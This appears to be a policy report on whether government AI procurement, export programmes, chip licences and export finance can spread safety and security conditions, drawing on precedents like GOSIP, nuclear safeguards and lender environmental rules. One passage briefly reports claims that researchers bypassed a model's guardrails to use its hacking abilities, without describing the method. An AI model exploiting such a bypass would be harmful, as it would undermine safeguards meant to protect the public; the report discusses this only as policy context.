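GOSIP was the US government's attempt to standardise computer networks. History of Computer Communications traces it to a meeting of 19 government organisations in September 1986. They wanted equipment from different manufacturers to work together, and chose OSI, a family of network protocols (rules for exchanging data) from international standards bodies. From August 1990, agencies had to buy products that met the government's OSI specification, which NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)*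 (1991) later updated.

The market adopted TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the internet, instead of OSI. GOSIP had a large loophole. It required agencies to buy OSI features but let them keep their preferred network products, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. According to a history quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), many network administrators kept using TCP/IP because the mandate covered only what they bought.

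Some participants in that mailing-list discussion had worked in the field. Dave Crocker (2022) recalls managing a team in the late 1980s that developed both OSI and TCP/IP software, though it could build OSI products only "to the extent the standards allowed". Support for OSI was centred in Europe, yet his company earned much of its TCP/IP revenue there. Another participant, Andy (2022), was sure that a GOSIP compliance plan "just went on a shelf". They were writing three decades later, but their recollections fit the history that Purvy quotes.

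A computer with a sleep mode saves electricity even if nobody else has one, but a network protocol is useful only if other people use it too. An office that switched entirely to OSI would have had trouble communicating with TCP/IP users, so although government purchasing could create sales of OSI products, it could not make them useful.

### When other customers follow

In the successful cases, suppliers could already make much of what the government wanted. Laptops already had sleep modes, and many cars had the required safety features. By contrast, under GOSIP, agencies were supposed to buy products based on standards that were still incomplete, while TCP/IP was familiar and available.

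Visible credentials also made it easy for other buyers to copy the government. An office manager could look for the Energy Star logo without measuring a computer's power use, and a company could ask a vendor for its accessibility documents. New York State, for example, adopted similar energy criteria for its own purchases.

But supply and a credential would not have been enough if commercial customers had disliked the result. Energy Star computers did the same work as before and cut electricity bills. OSI made network administrators' work harder. Carmakers expected little demand for safety, and the standards applied to every new car only after a law required it. People remember these few cases partly because the results were dramatic, so they can't show how often purchasing conditions spread.

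### Separate AI products for government

AI suppliers already sell separate versions of their products to government. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud. Anthropic announced Claude Gov that June for national security customers, and said these models refused less often when working with classified material. The old FedRAMP process had already led many cloud suppliers to build government versions, including Microsoft's GCC High.

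FedRAMP's reforms have since made it easier for agencies to use commercial products, and Perplexity's certification covers its enterprise service. The Foundation for American Innovation wants GSA to preserve this progress by keeping only a few basic terms in its common AI clause, such as data protection and incident reporting. Agencies would add stricter terms to individual orders. This would probably reduce the number of separate versions, but fewer safety terms could then spread to the wider market.

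An agency could also make it harder for a vendor to sell separate government and commercial versions by insisting on the version that commercial customers use. But the agency might then have to give up features it needs, such as hosting on a cloud approved for classified work.

### Conditions on the model, the service and the developer

A government purchasing condition on AI is more likely to spread if it applies to the underlying model than if it applies to a service's filters, hosting or terms, which developers can easily change for one customer. Training a separate frontier model would cost far more, so a government version will usually be adapted from a model that other customers also use.

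| Condition | Applies mainly to | How a developer could confine it to government | Likely effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The model | Release to commercial customers first | They benefit from the findings, but perhaps not from the wait |
| Incident reporting | The service | Report only to agencies | Better detection, but perhaps no reports |
| Weight security | The developer | Supply the government with a different model | Strong protection if the rule covers every copy |
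| Refusal behaviour | The service or the model | Use a separate filter or adapted model | Little change |

Suppose the benefits office will accept a new model only after a month of safety tests. The developer could release the model to commercial customers on 1 March and to the office on 1 April. If the tests found a dangerous fault, the developer could fix it for everyone, but commercial customers would already have used the faulty model for a month. The wider market would benefit from the findings without the developer adopting the practice of testing before release. To make testing come first for all customers, the government would have to require it before the model's first release to anyone, which would cost a large developer much more.

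To report incidents, a developer must first be able to detect them. Once it has built a monitoring system for its government service, it should be able to run the same system on its commercial service fairly cheaply. But it may be reluctant to tell commercial customers about each failure, because some might leave. Agencies could publish the reports they receive, without sensitive details, so that other customers learn about faults in products they also use.

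Weight security is the condition most likely to spread. If the government and commercial customers use the same weights, guarding only the government's copy achieves little, because a thief can get the same model by stealing any other copy. A useful condition would have to cover every copy, including those on the developer's research computers. Better security also rarely changes what customers see, so *L* should be close to zero. But a developer could still satisfy a badly written clause by securing only its government cloud.

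A visible certificate could help with both testing and security. A bank can't easily judge how well a developer protects its model weights, but it could ask for the certificate that federal agencies require, as some buyers already do with FedRAMP. The certificate would have to name the model and version, or the bank might rely on tests of a government version it can't buy.

Conditions on refusal behaviour are the least likely to spread, because a developer can add a filter or adapt a model to refuse less for a single customer, and customers notice unwanted refusals immediately. If a benefits office demanded stricter safeguards against fraud, the developer could apply them to that office alone. If the Pentagon had safeguards removed from its version, the benefits office and the public could still keep theirs.

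## Conditions on AI exports

Premise 5 also predicts that a government's conditions will spread to other countries. Domestic purchasing can spread them only indirectly, when a supplier sells foreign customers the same product it sells the government. Export policy can attach conditions to the foreign sale itself.

Suppose Brazil's social security agency wants to run an American chatbot on American chips in its own data centre. A US consortium could offer it a promoted package, with American diplomats backing the bid. If that backing came with a safety condition, the consortium could decline both and bid without the diplomats. But since 19 November 2026, anyone exporting advanced AI chips to a Brazilian buyer has also needed a licence, and its conditions are much harder to refuse.

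### The American AI Exports Program

The promoted packages come from Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* explains. Commerce set up the programme on the 90th day, then took more than a year to approve any packages.

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | President Trump signs the order | 0 |
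| 21 October 2025 | Commerce launches the programme | 90 |
| 1 April 2026 | Commerce invites proposals | 252 |
| 30 June 2026 | Applications close | 342 |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce designates 33 consortia | 481 |
| 30 November 2026 | Applications open for single deals | 495 |

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce planned to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. Even a complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by about 19 September. The first designations came two months after that and took more than twice as long as GSA took to write its AI clause and put it into effect.

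The first round was for "pre-set" consortia, standing groups of companies that can supply all five layers of a package, from hardware to applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that US commercial diplomats offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the sellers get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for public finance. (A recent executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in official documents.) The second phase lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

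### What applicants had to show

Trump's order, as quoted by CyberScoop, was meant to spread American "standards, and governance models" worldwide, as well as American products. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets firm rules about who makes and owns the technology, but no safety standard for it.

| Subject | What the call requires | Threshold |
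|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Disclosure of how much of its value comes from the US | 51% creates a presumption in the applicant's favour |
| Model ownership | Control by US owners, with an alternative route for some open-weight models | 51%, and no stake for a country of concern |
| Privacy and security | A description of the measures, and of the cybersecurity standards they would meet | None |
| Safety tests of the model | Nothing | None |
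| Incident reports after the sale | Nothing | None |

Commerce considers cybersecurity when it decides on applications, and the programme's website lists it as a possible ground for refusal. But the call names two NIST documents only as examples, and applicants may instead use "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". An official could reject a weak plan, but applicants cannot know in advance what counts as weak.

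Like FedRAMP, both NIST documents concern the security of information systems, so following them proves little about a model's behaviour. The call doesn't require an evaluation by CAISI, although CAISI is part of the same department.

Commerce could change this quickly by publishing a notice that modifies the call. It is less clear whether exporters would accept an expensive safety condition. Designation guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, and a consortium that needs neither has little to lose by staying out. Suppose designation brings a licence two months sooner for a sale that will earn $30 million. If the consortium uses a discount rate of 10% a year, the time saved is worth about $500,000. That would justify a safety test costing $200,000, but one costing $2 million would be worthwhile only if official backing also improved the consortium's chance of winning the sale.

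### How much to ask of exporters

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published by Just Security, Winter-Levy and Tawil criticise the programme for lacking direction. The call names no priority countries, never defines the "national interest" on which decisions depend, and explains its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. Such wide discretion also leaves room for favouritism. They worry more that the programme may support exports that would have happened anyway. The first project marketed under it was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already bought from American vendors and needed little persuasion to do so.

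They would have Commerce ask each company what specific obstacle is blocking its deal and how federal support would remove it. The answers would also show which companies need federal support enough to accept a safety condition in return.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had raised similar doubts in *Promoting the Stack*, written before Commerce issued the call. IAPS noted that the Gulf chip deals of May 2025 were necessary because those countries needed licences, and that the programme's effect would be harder to predict where companies could export without a licence. It hoped the call would specify what the security measures should be, who should own the infrastructure, and how much of the system should be made in the US. Commerce gave a figure for US hardware content but did not specify the security measures. IAPS also suggested that Commerce could ask for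 documents showing how exporters would prevent chip diversion and keep their services from helping an adversary's military.

There is a good case for attaching few conditions to AI exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil think American AI already competes on its merits in most of these markets, and that many governments want it but don't want to look dependent on Washington. France hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible US access, and eventually moved to a domestic vendor. Each condition the US adds also lets Chinese competitors offer looser terms. When companies find deals on their own, Winter-Levy and Tawil would largely limit the government's role to introductions and similar help.

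Even so, they would make support conditional on customer verification, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling. A government can take a light touch in choosing markets and products and still set a few firm conditions like these. Requiring one safety test per model could also be a fairly light condition, because several consortia could rely on the same result.

### Security conditions in chip licences

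Licences have come with more detailed conditions. In autumn 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an authorisation that let foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. An operator had to describe its physical and computer security, its ownership and its customers. It also had to send regular reports and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

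The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an attempt to extend such conditions across most of the world. It limited the number of chips that most countries outside a group of close allies could receive. Companies could exceed those limits if their data centres met security requirements, which drew on FedRAMP's baseline for high-impact systems. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models and required companies to protect any of those weights they stored abroad.

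A change of president was enough to stop the rule, the most ambitious American attempt to export AI security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. It completed the rescission in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which noted that the rule had "never been enforced".

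The Trump administration has negotiated with individual buyers instead. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A year later it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres that US companies operate there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) mentions "rigorous" rules on physical access, remote access and checking customers' identities, and says BIS will monitor compliance. It does not explain the rules or mention any test of the models that will run on the chips.

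Under a January 2026 rule, exporters can sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China only if an independent laboratory in the United States confirms the chips' performance. The exporter must also certify that American customers have enough supply, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the US. The buyer needs procedures for screening its own customers. A laboratory can check a chip's speed far more easily than a model's safety, so the performance requirement is one of the few AI export conditions that someone other than the seller can reliably verify.

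Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Beijing discouraged its AI companies from buying the H200, although it was better than the domestic chips available to them. Beijing wanted to direct demand to Chinese manufacturers. The American conditions therefore had no effect on companies that did not buy the chips.

### The rule on remote access

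A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country. BIS's November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres must look into who owns their customers. A data centre that already served such companies has 90 days to get a licence to continue serving them.

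The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule took effect the day it was published, and BIS will take comments for 60 days afterwards, so the rule has the same strengths and weaknesses as GSA's class deviations.

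The Brazilian agency would have to show that Chinese companies won't use its chips, but the rule doesn't require the chatbot to treat claimants fairly or resist jailbreaks. As in purchasing, the conditions mainly protect the government that writes them. Some also help others, because a secure data centre makes it harder to steal a dangerous model's weights.

### Proving where a chip is

Paper records can show where an exporter sent a chip, but smugglers may have moved it since. One proposal is to make chips prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes puts an upper limit on the distance:

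*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *d* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 km a second) and *t* is the time for the round trip.

If a chip replies to a server in São Paulo within 6 milliseconds, it is within 900 km of the server. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 18,000 km away, would take at least 120 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, unless someone had extracted the chip's secret key and was using it near the server.

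The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip. Location verification is cheap compared with inspections, especially since chips already have much of the necessary hardware. However, it can't show who is renting a chip or what model is running on it, so it wouldn't catch a Chinese company using chips in Malaysia over the internet.

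Buyers may also distrust location checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing the American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied there were any and argued that adding them would make chips less secure. A location check can work without a way to switch off the chip, but a foreign government might reasonably want proof that the chip has no such switch.

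### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

All these controls apply to chips or weights, but on 12 June 2026 Commerce also applied export controls to the use of finished models. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported or transferred its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

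The letter ordering Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to the models arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' guardrails and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It also warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model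 deployments". Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let the bureau notify a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

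Neither power clearly covers someone in Canada who types a question into a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations control the "release" of technology, which BIS has traditionally taken to mean the transfer of something like source code. A chatbot's user sees an answer but not the model's weights, architecture or code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside its control, and that a bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks that authority now.

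Commerce's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers to huge numbers of questions. But the regulations don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from such a program. The worldwide scope is even harder to defend, because the rule on military-intelligence users names particular countries. A directive limited to model weights would have had a firmer basis, since Lawfare calls them "the actual technology item itself". The November rule also avoids much of the problem by controlling the chips in a data centre.

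Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

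### What the government got in return

DW reported that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

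Commerce thus obtained a promise of incident reporting from a leading developer in 18 days, while GSA took 227 days to bring its notice requirement into effect. The promise isn't limited to a government version of the model. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI followed a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The pressure on Anthropic may have made refusing look riskier, although OpenAI was already discussing the voluntary testing framework with officials.

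The speed depended on leaving out nearly everything that would make the condition a reliable norm. The reported commitments neither set a test for Anthropic to pass nor define malicious activity, and Commerce decides whether the company has complied. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had ruled out ten days earlier, with even less process. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but under a statute with transparent rules.

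The directive also gave foreign customers a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that customers can run on their own hardware, and advertised "borderless" access. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promised advanced capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the directive. The developers must have built the models before it was issued, but the marketing shows that they saw American unreliability as a selling point.

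### Nuclear supply and international inspection

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for attaching verification to the export of a product. Before an American company can sell a reactor abroad, the US normally needs a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1978, the law has required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear material, whoever supplied it. They also need American consent to reprocess US-supplied fuel, a process that can yield plutonium for bombs. If they test a nuclear device, the US can demand its materials and equipment back.

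The buyer's government declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material it has and where. IAEA inspectors then compare the records with the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They use a fixed threshold, which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

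These conditions cover much more than the product sold. A country that buys one American reactor must open all its civilian nuclear sites to inspectors. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to accept tests of every model in order to sell one. States accepted such nuclear inspections partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.

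Nuclear suppliers took a long time to agree on common terms. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters began meeting the next year as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published guidelines in 1978. They did not generally require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear material until 1992. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that export conditions can spread verification, but not that they can do so quickly.

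### Buyers who refused and rivals who offered more

American pressure worked best on countries that depended on the United States for other things. In 1976 South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further than US law required and gave up both uranium enrichment and reprocessing, but Saudi Arabia long resisted the same terms.

Other buyers turned to suppliers outside the US. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology that the US would not provide. India refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection, so the 1978 law cut off American fuel for its Tarapur power station. France took over the supply in the early 1980s. France was by then a member of the suppliers' group, but the group's guidelines did not yet require inspection of all the buyer's sites.

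Even after 1992, commercial and strategic interests could override the rule. China joined the group in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept full inspection. China argued that an earlier agreement covered them, but this was disputed. In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which had spent 30 years promoting full inspection as a condition of export but wanted closer relations with India. India agreed to inspection of its civilian sites but not its military ones.

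### What AI lacks

AI chips have some of the features that made nuclear controls possible. They are physical, a few companies make the best ones, and an inspector can count them. A model is much harder to control because anyone with the weights can easily copy them without removing the original. An inspector who found every declared copy still couldn't be sure there were no others. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly contrast a commercial model with enriched uranium, which governments can physically contain.

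AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kg plutonium threshold used in nuclear safeguards. The diffusion rule controlled model weights according to the computing power used in training, which is easy to state but only loosely related to danger. The NSA has a threshold for hacking ability, but it is classified, so foreign buyers and other suppliers can't adopt it.

Nuclear inspectors also work for an agency to which both the United States and its rivals belong. The United States monitors the Qatar deal through BIS, and many governments would hesitate to give another country's officials the same access. They might more readily let an international body check chip locations and data-centre security, but the main suppliers would first have to agree to make its inspections a condition of sale. The United States and China have no such agreement for AI, and Chinese companies already give capable models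 away.

A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so its supplier can keep enforcing the conditions long after the sale. An American developer that provides a model over the internet keeps similar control, as the June directive showed. A supplier has no such control over a downloaded model, so the Brazilian agency could copy an open Chinese model onto servers it already owns and keep using it without anyone's permission.

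## Export credit and development finance

A government that lends a foreign buyer money for a data centre can keep some control over the data centre for years after the chips arrive. The borrower accepts the lender's conditions because the public loan is cheaper, longer or easier to get than a private one. The loan's value to the borrower therefore limits how much the lender can ask for.

### Loans, guarantees, insurance and equity

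The United States has two main agencies for export credit and development finance. EXIM is its export credit agency, and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) supports private projects abroad that serve American foreign policy or economic development.

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in Brazil, where the social security agency will run its chatbot. A public agency could support the company in four ways:

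- **Direct loan:** the agency lends its own money and sets the terms in the loan contract.
- **Guarantee:** the agency covers a commercial bank's losses, and the bank handles most of the dealings with the borrower.
- **Insurance:** the agency covers an exporter or investor against losses such as non-payment, war or seizure by a government. The insured company can lose its cover if it breaks the conditions, but the buyer may have promised nothing.
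- **Equity:** the agency buys a share of the project. It can't demand its money back over a broken promise, but it may get voting rights that outlast any loan.

The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) offers loans, guarantees, insurance and equity investment, while the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) offers all of these except equity. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026), EXIM would use insurance and guarantees for medium-term sales, such as cloud systems. Longer projects, such as data centres, could get direct loans.

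A lender can impose conditions at five stages.

| Stage | What the lender can do | Example for the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Exclude a project | Consider only operators that will screen their customers |
| Due diligence | Demand evidence and changes | Send an engineer to review the security plans |
| Conditions before payment | Withhold the money | Pay nothing until the security system works |
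| Continuing covenants | Require action while the debt lasts | Require incident reports and admit inspectors |
| Default | Stop further payments or demand early repayment | Call in the loan if the operator hides a theft of model weights |

A lender has the most leverage before it pays out the loan, when it loses little by refusing and the borrower still needs the money. Some large deals also face outside scrutiny at that point. EXIM's *Agenda of the Open and Closed Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2026) lists transactions that required notice to Congress, and at least one that required public comment.

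### What a cheaper loan is worth

Suppose the company borrows $1 billion, repays it in ten equal yearly instalments, and pays 1.5 percentage points less than the market rate after fees. It owes $1 billion during the first year, $900 million during the second, and so on down to $100 million in the tenth. Those balances add up to $5.5 billion, so the lower rate saves the company 1.5% of that, or $82.5 million.

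At a discount rate of 7%, the saving has a present value of about $64 million, most of it from the early years. If the company can get the money elsewhere, it won't accept conditions that cost more than that.

Security staff and outside audits at $4 million a year would cost about $28 million in present value over the ten years, so the company would agree. If the lender also barred it from serving customers who bring in $8 million of profit a year, the total cost would rise to $84 million and the company would borrow from a bank instead.

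The lender's leverage weakens as the company repays the loan. After five years only $22.5 million of the savings remain, and the company may prefer to refinance with a private bank to escape the conditions. A fee for early repayment would make refinancing less attractive.

### The OECD's limits on cheap credit

A 1.5-point discount is hard to offer to a strong borrower, because the main Western exporting countries have agreed not to compete by subsidising interest rates. Their agreement, the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, dates from 1978 and operates through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea take part, but China does not.

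For fixed-rate loans, the Arrangement sets a minimum interest rate, usually a government's borrowing cost plus one percentage point. Lenders must also charge a minimum fee for the risk that the borrower won't repay. The buyer must normally pay at least 15% of the contract price up front.

If a government borrows at 3.5%, the minimum rate it can charge on an export loan is about 4.5%. A risk fee equivalent to another point a year brings the borrower's cost to 5.5%. A company whose banks would charge 7% saves 1.5 points, but a large cloud company that can already borrow at 5% saves nothing.

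Much of the benefit therefore comes from longer terms and from cover for risks that private banks won't take. Since 2023 the Arrangement has allowed most projects up to 15 years to repay, and some climate-friendly ones up to 22. At 7% interest, a $1 billion loan repaid in equal instalments of principal over five years costs $270 million in its first year, while a 15-year loan costs about $137 million. A data centre that earns $160 million a year could afford the 15-year loan even without a discount, but not the five-year one. The lender could then ask for conditions costing far more than $64 million, since the data centre wouldn't be built without the loan.

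Long loans are less suitable for AI chips than for power stations. A lender should be wary of making a 15-year loan for equipment that may be obsolete in five years.

### What EXIM and DFC offer for AI

Congress told the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) to increase its financing for AI under a programme meant to counter Chinese competition (EXIM, 2025). *US Export Credit Agency Passes AI Initiative* (Fang and Fu, 2026) reports that EXIM's board approved the ExportAI Initiative by three votes to none on 21 May 2026. EXIM (2026) said the initiative would unlock "potentially billions in financing".

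The initiative, since renamed ExportSI, mainly loosens EXIM's usual rules. EXIM normally limits its support according to how much of an export comes from the United States. For technologies that the Commerce Department has designated, it will count some foreign content too. EXIM cites more than $80 million in extra support, roughly a third more than before, but does not describe the deal behind it. Exporters can also replace detailed certificates of origin with simplified statements, so EXIM will rely more on attestation.

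The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) lists chips, models, cybersecurity products and applications as eligible for financing. It requires a reasonable assurance of repayment but lists no safety test, incident reporting or security standard for the technology. The Commerce Department's call for export packages didn't require a safety test either, so a model could be designated as part of a package and receive a public loan without a safety test.

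EXIM has roughly $101 billion in unused lending capacity that could support the initiative. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* put the bank's legal ceiling at $135 billion and its current use at about $34.1 billion, but reported that EXIM had not disclosed how much would go to AI, or on what terms. That capacity also depends on Congress. *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Congress must decide in December 2026 whether to extend EXIM's remit or close it down. When Congress let the bank's authority lapse for five months in 2015, EXIM could manage existing loans but not make new ones.

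DFC has even more unused capacity. In December 2025 Congress renewed it until the end of 2031 and raised its ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion. It had only $43.4 billion outstanding at the end of fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC)* (2025). The law generally bars support in "wealthy" countries but exempts information technology, so DFC could help build a data centre there. It can lend or otherwise commit up to $5.125 billion to a single entity.

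DFC's head of investments, Conor Coleman, said the agency aimed to invest in AI data centres, according to *US development-finance agency targets AI, minerals in expansion*. But the Center for Global Development's *DFC’s New Direction* found that mining, oil and gas accounted for 91% of the $1.28 billion in the agency's seven new commitments in the first half of fiscal year 2026.

In August 2025, before it launched ExportAI, EXIM approved a $66 million guarantee for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, with equipment from Cybastion, a small company in Washington. EXIM's *Export-Import Bank of the United States Board of Directors Approves* (2025) said the deal displaced Chinese competition and would support American jobs. The announcement mentioned no technical or safety conditions, though the contract may contain some. EXIM's ExportSI page names no borrowers or completed deals.

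DFC must consider a project's environmental and social impact, as well as workers' rights and human rights. Its review of a data centre could therefore cover the water supply and the builders' working conditions but not the models the centre will run.

### How lenders adopted environmental rules

Lenders have much more experience with environmental conditions. Congress told EXIM in 1992 to review the environmental effects of the projects it supported, and EXIM introduced detailed procedures in 1995. In 1996 EXIM declined to support sales of equipment for China's Three Gorges Dam because it lacked evidence that the project would meet its environmental guidelines. Export credit agencies in countries such as Germany and Canada backed their own suppliers. American exporters lost a large deal, and China still built the dam.

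The United States then pressed other governments to adopt similar rules. In 2003 OECD members agreed on the Common Approaches, under which export credit agencies screen projects for environmental harm and compare them with international standards. Projects with the greatest potential for harm need a full impact assessment. EXIM's procedures took eight years to lead to a common rule, even among allies.

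Private banks moved faster. A group met in London in October 2002, and ten banks launched the Equator Principles the following June. They needed only eight months because they borrowed environmental policies from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies. More than 120 institutions eventually joined.

In 2006 the IFC replaced those policies with its Performance Standards, which the Equator banks also adopted. The eight current standards cover subjects such as pollution, working conditions, biodiversity and the resettlement of people who live on a project's land. For a risky project, the borrower agrees to an action plan with dates, which the loan contract makes binding. Export credit agencies use the same standards under the Common Approaches, so a dam builder who fails one lender's review can expect similar questions from the next.

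Banks can leave the Equator Principles. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup did so in 2024, although Citigroup had been one of the ten founders.

### Changed behaviour or more paperwork

Lenders' influence is clearest in cases where they had not yet lent any money. In the early 2000s Sakhalin Energy, a consortium then led by Shell, planned an undersea pipeline near the feeding grounds of the endangered western grey whale, off Russia's Pacific coast. It wanted loans from several public lenders, whose concerns led to a review by independent scientists. In 2005 the company moved the planned route about 20 km south. The whales benefited from the lenders' scrutiny even though some of the lenders never financed the project.

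The IFC had less success after it lent $450 million in 2008 for a coal-fired power station at Mundra in India. The loan contract required the operator to follow an environmental and social action plan and let the IFC withdraw its support if the operator didn't. According to the US Supreme Court in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the IFC's internal audit found that the operator had not complied and criticised the IFC's supervision. Local fishermen and farmers sued the IFC, which claimed complete immunity. The Supreme Court rejected that claim, but lower courts later dismissed the case because the relevant conduct had mostly taken place outside the United States.

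A lender in this position that demands its money back may bankrupt the project and lose both the loan and its influence. Its staff also usually get more credit for completing deals than for enforcing the terms of old ones. In a 2010 review, the World Bank's independent evaluators found inadequate environmental and social supervision in more than a third of the Bank's projects.

The evidence on private banks is weaker. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that had adopted the Equator Principles had better social responsibility policies than those that hadn't. But banks with good policies were probably more likely to adopt the principles, and better policies are not evidence of less environmental damage. Borrowers clearly produced many more impact assessments, but it is harder to tell how often an assessment changed a project. That seems to depend heavily on whether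 the lender could still refuse to finance it.

### Coal plants and Chinese money

The OECD's coal rules were stricter because they excluded projects instead of requiring an assessment. In November 2015 the members of the Arrangement agreed to stop financing most of the less efficient coal-fired power stations, with exceptions for small and medium plants in poor countries. The limits took effect in January 2017. The OECD estimated that they would have ruled out more than two-thirds of the coal projects members supported between 2003 and 2013.

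Officials could check the main limits from a plant's design, so the rule was much easier to apply than a general duty to protect the environment. But efficient plants still qualified, and in 2020 Japanese and South Korean agencies agreed to finance Vung Ang 2, a large coal plant in Vietnam. The members did not agree to end support for nearly all new coal plants until October 2021.

Chinese lenders had no such limits. In 2017 China's export-import bank agreed to lend about €614 million for a new coal unit at Tuzla in Bosnia. The project later ran into trouble when General Electric, which was due to supply important equipment, stopped building coal plants. Even with a Chinese loan in place of Western money, the project couldn't easily replace its supplier. In September 2021 President Xi Jinping promised that China would build no new coal power projects abroad. By then renewable energy had become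 much cheaper, so it is hard to tell how many coal plants the OECD rules prevented.

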